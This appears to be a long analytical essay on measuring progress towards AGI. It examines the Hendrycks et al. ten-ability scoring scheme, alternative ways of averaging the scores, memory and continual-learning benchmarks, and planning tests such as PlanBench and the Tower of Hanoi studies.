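Hendrycks and colleagues divided each ability into narrower ones, described the tasks for each, gave examples and often added a minimum score on an existing benchmark. Scoring isn't automated, but anyone can use these descriptions to test a model by hand and publish an estimate. They preferred this to a fixed dataset because datasets usually cover their subject poorly, and because testers can switch to better tests as they appear. They advise testers to reword questions in case a model has trained on them. However, two careful people can arrive at different totals, and the paper doesn't report how closely independent graders agree.

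The rules for a few items show how much the standard varies:

- **Science (2 points):** top marks in two of physics, chemistry and biology on Advanced Placement exams, which American school pupils take for university credit.
- **Induction (4 points):** private sets of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which one has to complete a pattern of shapes. A model gets two points for reaching the 90th percentile of people when it sees the puzzles as pictures, and two more for doing so when it reads them as descriptions. Scores from the 50th to the 90th percentile earn one point each time.
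- **Avoiding hallucination (4 points):** fewer than 5 per cent invented answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without a search engine.
- **Visual reasoning (2 points):** more than 80 per cent on each of five benchmarks, one of which consists of reading clocks.
- **Speed (10 points):** one point for each of ten simple tasks that the model does at least as fast as the average well-educated adult.

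A model needs only average speed for full marks in one ability but must reach the 90th percentile for full marks on part of another. Full marks in mathematics also require competition geometry and multivariable calculus, which many graduates never learned or have forgotten. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100 per cent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a degree. Their results table includes no human score. Until a group of graduates takes the whole set of tests, we won't know whether a typical one would score 95 per cent or 75, and GPT-5's score of 57 per cent doesn't mean that it has 57 per cent of a typical graduate's ability.

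A zero is also easy to misread, because a model that passes four of the five visual reasoning benchmarks gets the same score as a model that can't see. A model earns the two points only by passing all five.

### What is behind the scores

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero out of ten for long-term memory storage, which *A Definition of AGI* calls perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI. In these tests, the model learns something in one session and has to use it in another, after the equivalent of 48 hours or a week of other experiences. It might have to recall a 3,000-word story, match names to faces, repeat a phone number or remember how a user likes to sign emails. The paper argues that long contexts and search engines can hide this weakness from users.

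Both models scored four points for retrieval, for a different reason. They earned four of the six points for fluency, such as listing many ideas quickly, but none of the four for avoiding hallucination. A model could hallucinate far less and still earn none of those four points until it met the 5 per cent threshold.

The two models also score the same for speed, although GPT-5 is much more capable. Both read, write and do simple sums quickly enough, and both failed the other seven tasks. Many of these involve images or sound, which GPT-4 could not process and GPT-5 processed slowly. Reasoning time counts towards response time, so a model can lose speed points by reasoning longer to solve harder problems.

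Both profiles are now old. In August 2026 the paper's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody else appears to have published a full profile of a later model. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 per cent was unlikely within a year. Without new scores, nobody can say how much closer later models have come to it.

### Three ways to combine ten scores

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total "could be misleading". They say a system could score 90 per cent overall but zero on memory storage, and that this form of amnesia would severely limit it. They recommend publishing the profile alongside the total. Results from *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several cognitive domains, support this advice, since some models with similar overall scores have visibly different profiles across its seven categories.

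Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and rejects the arithmetic mean as a way to combine the scores, because it lets an exceptional ability make up for a missing one. The alternative is a family of averages called generalised means:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score for ability $i$ as a fraction of full marks, $n$ is the number of abilities, and $p$ controls how much a low score pulls down the result. A system with only two abilities, one at 100 per cent and one at 25, shows the effect:

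| Value of $p$ | Name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 62.5% |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 50% |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 40% |
| Towards −∞ | Minimum | 25% |

At $p = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so its limit, the geometric mean, takes its place. This is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores.

The rules differ in how far a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Under the arithmetic mean, a ten-point gain in one ability offsets a ten-point loss in another. Under the geometric mean, doubling one score offsets halving another, so a lost point is harder to offset when the score is already low, and nothing can make up for a zero. Under the minimum, improving any ability but the weakest leaves the overall score unchanged.

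Fourati rejects the minimum as a measure of progress because it doesn't change until the weakest ability does, and considers the arithmetic mean too generous. The proposed measure is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which is the area under the curve of $M_p$ divided by the length of the interval:

$$M_{\text{area}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

This gives 7 per cent for GPT-4 and 24 per cent for GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure uses an earlier profile, which totalled 58. The final profile gives about 23 per cent.

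The geometric mean of GPT-5's final profile is easy to work out by hand:

$$(0.9 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 \times 0 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.3)^{1/10} = 0$$

The zero is the score for memory storage. If we replace it with 1 and keep the other scores, the product is about 0.0073 and its tenth root is 0.61. The next table shows the same calculation for other changes to the profile.

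| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as published | 57% | 0% | 23% |
| With 1 point out of 10 for memory storage | 58% | 49% | 48% |
| With 3 points | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| With all 10 points | 67% | 61% | 61% |
| Full marks for everything except memory storage, which stays at 0 | 90% | 0% | 38% |

The last row shows the amnesiac system that Hendrycks and colleagues imagined. It scores far higher than a GPT-5 with perfect memory under their arithmetic mean, but far lower under Fourati's measure. A developer who wanted the best score on Fourati's measure would therefore work on memory first.

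The second row shows a serious problem with the stricter rules, which are meant to reward balance but depend heavily on whether one grader awards one point. A model earns that point by remembering the gist of stories after two days. Earning it would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 0 to 49 per cent, while the other nine points together would add only 12 percentage points. Fourati gives a similar example, a speculative "GPT-6" with 3 points for memory storage, and considers the large gain a merit because removing a critical weakness should help the whole system. But a model that can remember stories and still forgets faces, procedures and its user's instructions has not removed the weakness.

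Another weakness of the geometric mean is that it depends heavily on how zeros are handled. Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of $10^{-6}$ and so reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5, where the exact value is 0. On the final profile, a floor of $10^{-3}$ would give 31 per cent, and a floor of $10^{-9}$ would give 8 per cent. The averaged measure depends much less on the floor, and would fall only from 23 to 22 per cent without one.

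Fourati also applies the geometric mean within each ability, to show that the ten scores are too generous. GPT-5's 70 per cent for reasoning becomes 5 per cent if all the narrower abilities have equal weight. The drop is caused by a single failure, on a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. That test was worth one point in the original scheme. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, and half marks for induction, so 5 per cent does not seem to describe its results better than 70 per cent does.

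Fourati argues that the stricter measure is more accurate because its scores are close to the models' results on two hard benchmarks. GPT-5 gets 24 per cent on the measure, and two versions of it scored about 18 and 10 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. GPT-4 gets 7 per cent, and it scored 6 per cent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. This evidence is weak because the designers of a benchmark decide how hard it is, and scores on an easier set of puzzles would have matched the arithmetic mean instead. Two models and two benchmarks are also too few to distinguish a real relationship from a coincidence.

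### Is a mind like an engine?

The strict rules are based on the idea that a system is only as good as its weakest part. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a system to a high-performance engine, in which defective parts limit the horsepower however good the others are. The analogy fits badly with their own total, because adding up points for the parts is a poor way to estimate the power of an engine that one bad part can limit.

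But the analogy doesn't fit GPT-5 well either, because a missing ability limits the tasks that use it and may not affect the rest. An engine won't run without a fuel pump, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, reading and writing despite scoring zero for memory storage. Those tests fit into one session, so the model never had to store anything for later. It would have much more trouble with a two-month project that depends on what a client said in the first week.

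This suggests another rule, which neither paper proposes. Score each task by the weakest ability it needs, then average over the tasks. Suppose that every task needs the same number of abilities and that all combinations are equally common. GPT-5's profile then gives:

| Abilities needed per task | GPT-5's average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 3 | 28% |
| 4 | 22% |
| 10 | 0% |

If each task needs only one ability, the result is the arithmetic mean, and if each needs all ten, it is the minimum. Fourati's 24 per cent corresponds to tasks that need three or four. Hendrycks and colleagues say that complex tasks rarely use one ability alone, and their examples involve two or three: advanced mathematics needs mathematical skill and reasoning, and following a film needs hearing, vision and working memory. These examples suggest that the arithmetic mean is too high for complex work, though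 the right figure depends on the tasks. Real tasks don't combine abilities at random, and people tend to give a model the work it is good at. GPT-5 will do far better than any of these averages at answering written questions, but worse than most of them at managing a long project.

The calculation also assumes that one ability can never substitute for another within a task. This is too strict, since a user can paste last week's notes into the context window and get some of the benefit of memory.

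Fourati supports the weakest-part view with evidence from human psychology. People's abilities are correlated, which is the basis of the *g* factor, and research, including work on children, links limits in working memory and processing speed to weaker reasoning. The correlation proves little by itself, because good health and schooling could improve every ability at once even if no ability depended on another. The evidence about working memory is more relevant because it concerns one ability limiting another. GPT-5 isn't a clear counterexample, even though it scored 7 points for reasoning and only 4 for working memory. It got full marks for working memory with text, which is the kind that written reasoning problems need, and lost its points on sounds and images.

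### Equal weights and the choice of items

Hendrycks and colleagues give each ability a weight of 10 per cent because they want to favour breadth and do not know which abilities matter most in an AI. Reasoning might deserve more weight because, in people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning are good predictors of results on other cognitive tests. The researchers doubt that this correlation has to hold for AI systems, but accept that other weights could be reasonable.

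Equal weighting still favors some skills over others, because each ability's ten points have to be divided among narrower skills. Planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, while transcribing speech is worth four. Fourati objects to the low weight of adaptive planning and suspects that some items overlap. The scoring does allow for some overlap. Visual working memory gets four points and the text and sound versions get two each, because the tests of reading and hearing already cover part of them. The narrower scores are also published, so anyone who thinks planning deserves more can recalculate the total.

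The total changes only moderately with the weights. If we raise the weight of any one ability from 10 to 20 per cent and shrink the others in proportion, GPT-5 scores between 51 and 62 per cent. No choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 scores at least as high on every ability. The evidence of progress between the two models therefore doesn't depend on the weights, but the estimate of how far GPT-5 is from AGI does.

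How one divides the mind into abilities can matter much more. McGrew's table of 16 abilities, as listed in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues use a later form of the theory that separates storage from retrieval. If we recombine them, GPT-5 scores 4 out of 20 points for long-term memory, or 20 per cent, and there are nine abilities to average. For the same model, the arithmetic mean rises from 57 to 61 per cent, but the geometric mean rises from 0 to 54. Because a single zero reduces the geometric mean to zero, using it requires a much better reason for dividing abilities in one place and not another.

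*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, credits the framework with taking its structure from an existing theory, so nobody can drop the abilities a system lacks after seeing its results and declare that it has passed. This is an advantage over lists that critics compile after seeing a model fail. But the review distinguishes CHC theory from the later decisions about how to adapt its tests to AI and how to weight them. The theory's long record in human psychology does not justify those decisions or establish that its tests measure the same abilities in a model.

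The visual generation items are an example of such a decision. A model can earn three points by producing pictures and short videos, such as a horse with eight legs or a bear catching a fish. An educated adult can imagine these things but usually needs tools and training to show them to anyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this difference but keep the items because they consider turning an abstract idea into a new image a critical part of general intelligence today. Even if this ability is useful, it is unclear why it should be worth three times as much as planning.

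The same theory can support different ways of scoring generality. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives a system 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of several domains. Half the total comes from the average over the cognitive domains, such as verbal and quantitative reasoning, and the other half from a single sensory and motor domain, because the human mind depends so heavily on having a body. A system with perfect cognitive marks and zero for sensing and movement would score 50 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme leaves movement and touch out of the total.

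## Persistent memory and continual learning

GPT-5 scored zero out of ten for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, losing more points there than on any other ability. Yet it remembers some things, since it can name the capital of Mongolia and repeat a sentence from earlier in the conversation. Whether it deserved a zero depends on what kind of memory AGI requires and whether a file of notes counts as memory.

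### Kinds of memory

A system built on a language model can also keep information outside its weights and context window, such as in a folder of notes that lasts from one session to the next.

Such a system can learn from experience by changing its store, its weights or both. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, expresses this as

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

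Here $\theta_n$ stands for the weights after $n$ updates, $s_n$ for everything the harness retains outside the weights, $e_n$ for new experience, and $U_n$ for the procedure that turns experience into an update. If the weights are frozen, all learning goes into $s$. This still counts as continual learning under the benchmark's definition, but it would not satisfy Akinrele and colleagues, who object to memory that stays outside the model.

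Storing information is different from retrieving it. GPT-5 scored zero for storage but four points for retrieval, because the retrieval tests draw on what it learned in training. If a system that keeps notes forgets a birthday, it may never have written the date down, or it may have failed to find the note. These failures look the same to the user but need different fixes.

Remembering a fact is also different from gaining a skill. Burnell and colleagues list memory for facts, events and skills separately, and note that people can learn skills independently of facts. People don't learn to swim by memorising a description of swimming, whereas a language model can follow a written procedure for cleaning a dataset the first time it reads it. But some of what a programmer learns from a year of working on the same code, such as a sense of which fixes tend to cause problems, is hard for anyone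 to write down.

### The "contortions" argument

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that "capability contortions", in which a strength makes up for a weakness, mask current systems' lack of memory and create an illusion of generality.

One substitute for long-term memory is a long context window, which lets a model reread all of a company's code for every task instead of learning it. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is inefficient and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. The other substitute is document search, which they say hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably recall facts from its training, and it has no lasting record of its private interactions that it can update. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that continually adjusts the model's weights.

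The objections to long contexts are about performance, so they can be tested. Someone who listened to speech for 16 hours a day at 150 words a minute would hear about 290,000 words in two days, or roughly 380,000 tokens. That fits in the million-token window that several models now offer. A week of listening would exceed the window, at about 1.3 million tokens, and images would take up much more space. So Hendrycks and colleagues are right about weeks of context, at least for now, but less clearly so about days.

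Their objection to document search is partly about design. They say it is no substitute for the "holistic, integrated memory" that genuine learning requires. Burnell and colleagues reject this kind of requirement, since they would judge only how well a system retains information. They agree that a robust system should keep learning and retaining information after its training, but they don't prescribe where it should store that information.

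### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described a useful test case in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook. To visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. Their argument relied on Otto always having the notebook with him, being able to consult it easily and trusting what he finds there.

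Hendrycks and colleagues' rules for testing storage forbid external tools. If Otto's notebook counts as an external tool, he has to take the test without it and will probably fail. The result would accurately describe his brain, which would be useful to his doctor, but it would be a poor predictor of whether he will get to the museum.

Burnell and colleagues' approach predicts Otto's arrival better, but someone must decide whether the notebook is part of him. They admit that testing a system together with its tools can spoil the result, since a system that looks up a battle on the internet shows that it can search, not that it remembers history. The notebook seems different to both memory researchers and laypeople because Otto wrote it himself, from his own experience.

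 A private record of one's own past is a reasonable candidate for memory, and the internet is not.

Even so, Otto is worse off than Inga, whether or not the notebook counts as part of his mind. He has to guess in advance what will matter, while Inga remembers many things she never decided to remember. He also has to realise that he should look in the notebook. Burnell and colleagues call a related ability prospective memory, such as remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop. If a friend moves house, Otto may correct the address on one page and leave the old directions on another. He also can't gain a skill such as swimming by writing it down.

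These are all failures to do something, so a good enough test would reveal them without any rule about how the system must work. This favours DeepMind's position over the contortions argument. A system whose notes are a poor substitute for memory should perform worse on some task, and if it never does, it is hard to say what it lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues are still right that a short test can miss the difference, because good notes can make up for missing memory over a few hours.

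### Notes, search and summaries

A textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, divides the technical routes to memory into explicit memory management, long contexts with compression, and further training. Explicit memory management typically works like this:

1. During or after a conversation, a model picks out statements worth keeping, such as "the user is allergic to nuts".
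2. The harness stores each statement with an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. When a new request arrives, the harness computes its embedding and finds the nearest stored statements.
4. The harness adds those statements to the context window, and the model answers.

Any step can fail. The model may not save the allergy, or a request to plan a picnic may not be similar enough to the saved note to retrieve it. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) notes that systems of this type differ mainly in how they construct memories, how they organise and retrieve them, and how they limit the resources they use. A simpler design skips the search and has the model maintain one page of notes, which the harness shows it at every step. This avoids missing a note during retrieval, but the page has to stay short.

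When a conversation outgrows the context window, the harness can compress it by replacing the older part with a summary. The programming tools Claude Code and Codex do this automatically. Like Otto, the model that writes the summary has to guess what will matter. If it leaves out why the system rejected a repair, the system may try the same repair again.

### Changing the weights

Further training could in principle give a model something closer to Inga's memory. The basic step is

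$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ measures the model's error on the new material, $\nabla L_{\text{new}}$ is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Nothing in the formula refers to the old material, but the old knowledge depends on the same weights. Training on the new can therefore erase the old, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* traces the discovery to experiments in 1989. Later remedies include replaying old examples alongside the new ones, discouraging changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, and adding new weights for new tasks.

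Teaching a model new facts can make it forget much of what it already knew. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model learned new facts and was then tested on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89 per cent when the researchers retrained all its weights, and by 71 per cent when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. Hendrycks and colleagues give LoRA as their example of how a memory module might work, so their suggestion would need some protection against forgetting.

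The researchers' own method reduced the loss to 11 per cent while teaching the model the new facts equally well. Their model has a large table of memory slots, and each text activates only a few of them. Training changes only the slots that the new fact activates strongly and that the original training material seldom activated, so most of the old knowledge stays unchanged.

Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, tried the method on a much smaller scale, with a Qwen model of half a billion weights and multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Forgetting was again slight, and both measures of older ability stayed within about one point of the original model. But the score on the medical questions rose by only 2.5 percentage points, less than with LoRA or full retraining. The original finding, that the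 method limits forgetting without reducing new learning, may not hold for every task.

How much a model forgets also depends on the kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers it is given. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting even when both methods reach the same score on the new task. The proposed reason is that a task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models and attributed it to training on the model's own answers. Answers that are only approximately the model's own may be enough to limit forgetting, which would reduce the computation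 needed.

This is encouraging for skills but less so for private facts. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that a model already gives occasionally, and a model that has never seen a user's phone number is unlikely to produce it by chance. Storing the number in a file is quicker and more accurate, and the user can delete the file.

### What the benchmarks measure

Older memory benchmarks mostly ask questions about past conversations. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) describes three. LoCoMo uses long dialogues spread over many sessions. LongMemEval uses histories of about 115,000 tokens and includes questions about facts that have changed and questions that a system should decline to answer. BEAM uses histories of up to 10 million tokens. Many current models can fit 115,000 tokens in their context window, so a system can do well on LongMemEval without any lasting memory. This is much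 harder with BEAM's longest histories.

Answering a question about a fact also doesn't show that a system will use that fact. *When Does Memory Help?* therefore introduces MERIT, a test that checks what the system has done by the end of a task. In its hard tier, the system must act on the latest version of a fact that has changed. This is like asking Otto to go to his friend's new house instead of asking him for the address.

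Learning from experience needs a different design again, because a capable system may do well on the last task in a series without having learned anything from the earlier ones. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, dealt with this by running each system twice, once with its memory of earlier problems and once with a fresh start on every problem. They defined normalised gain as

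$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{memory}} - \bar{r}_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{fresh}}}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average score in each condition and $r_{\max}$ is the best possible score. If a system averages 0.40 with fresh starts and 0.55 with memory, and the maximum is 1, memory has given it 0.15 of the 0.60 it could have gained, or 25 per cent.

The benchmark has six kinds of work, including sales forecasting, poker and repairs to software. In one of them, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables have obscure names, and scores higher the fewer queries it uses. Halfway through, the names and formats change, so some of what it has learned becomes wrong. The researchers averaged five runs per task. These are the results for the three models they tested with more than one form of memory:

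| Model | Form of memory | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in the context window | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with automatic summaries | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notes kept by the model | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in the context window | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
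| GPT-5.4 | Codex, with automatic summaries | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, a playbook updated after each problem | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notes kept by the model | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notes kept by the model | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history in the context window | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.20 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than using dedicated memory systems. The results for Claude and for two of the memory systems tested with GPT-5.4 fit that conclusion. But Mem0 tied with the full history on gain, at the same cost, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with notes, though the margins of error overlap.

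The results are some evidence against the contortions argument, which treats long context as an expensive makeshift. Long context was among the best ways to learn and usually cost no more than the alternatives. However, each series had only tens of problems, far short of the weeks of work over which Hendrycks and colleagues expect long contexts to fail. Asawa and colleagues also didn't test any system that changes its weights, so their results provide no evidence that Inga's kind of memory would do better.

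The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The leading system learned clearly in sales forecasting and in mapping radio channels, but hardly at all in poker, software or studies of disease. Some systems held on to early mistakes after feedback had exposed them. GPT-5.4, given its full history, adapted while conditions stayed the same but carried over almost nothing when they changed. These failures support the objection by Akinrele and colleagues that having access to new information is not the same as revising beliefs. They don't show that the outside store is to blame, since a model that misreads its own history would probably also write bad notes and learn the wrong lessons when its weights are updated.

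A more capable model does not necessarily learn better. With full histories, Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4 per cent, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2 per cent. We can't yet compare any of these figures with human performance, because the main results have no human baseline.

*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, uses newer models and longer assignments. It has 120 tasks of five levels each, and later levels build on earlier work. In one task, an engineer's assistant first lists the faults in an old processor design and ends by writing warnings for customers who bought the chip. The models' weights stay frozen, but the harness can carry notes and skills from task to task. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67 per cent of the levels when it could revise each failed submission once, and completed all five levels in 23.3 per cent of the tasks.

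The scoring makes these results look worse than they are. Each level has a checklist of about 27 items on average, and a system that misses one item fails the level and forfeits all later ones. A system with a 75 per cent chance of passing each level it reached would pass about 46 per cent of all levels and complete 24 per cent of the tasks, which is close to the actual result. Unlike normalised gain, the completion rate also doesn't isolate memory, since a system that was better at engineering but had no memory would score higher too. Feedback and a second attempt raised the typical score by 5.3 percentage points, but some of that increase would come from a second attempt alone.

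Other new benchmarks arrange related tasks in sequence, from software repairs to forecasts based on successive days' news. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) does this with machine-learning research, and separately measures how earlier experience changes an agent's starting point, exploration and final result. These measurements could help show whether a system has gained a skill or only saved an answer.

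### Whether the zero still holds

Hendrycks and colleagues ban external tools but don't specify whether a product's own memory feature counts as one. This ambiguity was already a problem in October 2025, when ChatGPT had such a feature, and it matters more now that agents such as Codex can choose which experience to retain and reuse.

Zero is still the correct score for the model alone. A model with frozen weights and an empty context window starts every session in the same state, however capable it is.

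If the score is for the whole system, I would expect zero to be wrong, and the scoring rules suggest by how much.

Six of the ten points are for things that text notes can hold: a user's preferences, a named procedure, the gist of a story, the order of past conversations, a phone number and a list of words. The other four involve faces, voices, films and diagrams, which are harder to keep as text. A system with good notes might therefore earn up to six points, which would raise GPT-5's total from 57 to 63 per cent. It would score zero only if it failed even to return a phone number it had saved in a file. Nobody appears to have published results from these tests for a system with its memory switched on, so six is a guess at the maximum and the true score could be lower.

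## Planning

Planning means working out in advance what to do, and the frameworks differ on how well current systems do it. Hendrycks and colleagues assign planning one point out of 100, and in October 2025 they gave GPT-5 that point. Four months later, Hassabis called long-term planning a gap, saying in Asianet Newsable's *Google DeepMind CEO on AI safety, agentic systems at India summit* (2026) that current systems "can plan over the short term" but not over years, as people do. He also included long-term planning in his definition of AGI, according to Sharma, in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. Both assessments could be right, since planning a trip is very different from planning the next ten years.

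### A planning problem

The simplest kind of planning problem leaves nothing to chance and nothing out of the description. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, define it roughly as

$$P = \langle F, A, I, G \rangle$$

Here $F$ is the set of facts that can be true or false, $A$ is the set of actions, $I$ contains the facts that are true at the start, and $G$ contains the facts that must be true at the end. A state $s$ is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action $a$ has preconditions, facts it makes true, $\mathrm{add}(a)$, and facts it makes false, $\mathrm{del}(a)$. If the preconditions are all true, the action changes the state to

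$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

A plan is a list of actions that starts from $I$, never violates a precondition and ends in a state where everything in $G$ is true.

One of PlanBench's examples has four blocks in two stacks, with red on blue and yellow on orange. A hand can hold one block at a time, and can take a block only if it is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. The goal is to get orange onto red. Four actions are enough:

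| Action | What must be true first | What becomes true | What stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow is on orange and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds yellow; orange is clear | Yellow is on orange and clear; the hand is empty |
| Put yellow down | The hand holds yellow | Yellow is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds yellow |
| Pick up orange | Orange is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds orange | Orange is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
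| Stack orange on red | The hand holds orange; red is clear | Orange is on red and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds orange; red is clear |

GPT-4 solved this problem in six actions, because it also moved red to the table before putting orange on it. Its plan was valid but not the shortest.

Four blocks can be arranged in 73 ways and ten blocks in about 59 million, so searching through all the arrangements soon becomes impractical. But every solvable problem of this kind can be solved by putting all the blocks on the table, then building the required stacks from the bottom up. A system that uses this method can produce a valid plan, though often a long one, without searching.

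### Five activities with one name

People use "planning" for at least five activities:

- **Finding a plan:** working out what to do in an unfamiliar problem.
- **Recalling a plan:** applying a known recipe, such as the one for blocks.
- **Checking a plan:** deciding whether a proposed list of actions would work.
- **Carrying out a plan:** performing each action correctly and keeping track of the state.
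- **Keeping to a goal:** pursuing it for weeks or years, and changing the plan when circumstances change.

On PlanBench, GPT-4 found a valid plan for 34 per cent of the block-stacking problems. It did better at judging a given plan and identifying what was wrong with it (59 per cent), and at reusing the beginning of a plan from the prompt (65 per cent). It correctly predicted the result of a list of actions only 32 per cent of the time. PlanBench also tests replanning after an unexpected change, but each problem fits in a single prompt, so none of the tests measures whether a model can keep to a goal for weeks.

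The frameworks choose different activities from this list:

| Source | What "planning" covers |
|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Tasks such as planning a trip, as one part of on-the-spot reasoning |
| Burnell and colleagues | One of the executive functions, alongside holding back an impulse |
| Valmeekam and colleagues | Finding, checking, reusing and repairing plans for fully specified problems |
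| Akinrele and colleagues | Planning and adapting actions, as part of forming goals and pursuing them over time |
| Hassabis | Coherent plans that extend over years |

GPT-5's full marks therefore don't contradict Hassabis, and its score shouldn't be lowered if it failed to run a company for five years.

### Disguised blocks

Names such as "block" and "stack" let a model rely on similar text from its training and make little use of the stated rules. To test for this, Valmeekam and colleagues gave the objects and actions misleading or random names. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky, 2024) includes one such vocabulary, in which picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast", and a block on top of another "craves" it. Renaming does not change the problem, and a conventional planning program solves both versions equally well.

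*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested language models on 600 problems about stacking three to five blocks, and on the same problems disguised with unrelated words such as "feast" and "craves". The best ordinary model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 63 per cent of the problems with the normal names, but no ordinary model solved 5 per cent of the disguised ones. People would probably find the disguised problems harder too, so a moderate drop would prove little, but a drop almost to zero suggests that the models had not been working from the rules. GPT-4 solved only 10 per cent even when the prompt explained how to translate the disguised names back.

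OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason in steps, did much better. It solved 98 per cent of the normal problems, 53 per cent of the disguised ones and 37 per cent when the names were random strings. But it solved only 24 per cent of larger problems with normal names, which needed at least 20 actions. It also correctly identified only 27 of 100 impossible problems, and produced a complete but useless plan for 54 of them.

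### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models had a more basic limit (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They gave the models puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain point. The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as an intermediate stop. The solver may move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks has $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

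Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on, almost always solved the puzzle with five disks, but the models began to fail at about eight. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. They did no better when the prompt contained the complete algorithm. This result matters most for planning, because a model that has the algorithm doesn't need to find a plan, only to carry it out.

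Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. One complaint, about the River Crossing puzzle, was plainly correct. In this puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. With the three-person boat that Shojaee and colleagues used, puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution, but they counted the models' answers to these as failures. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved in 11 moves.

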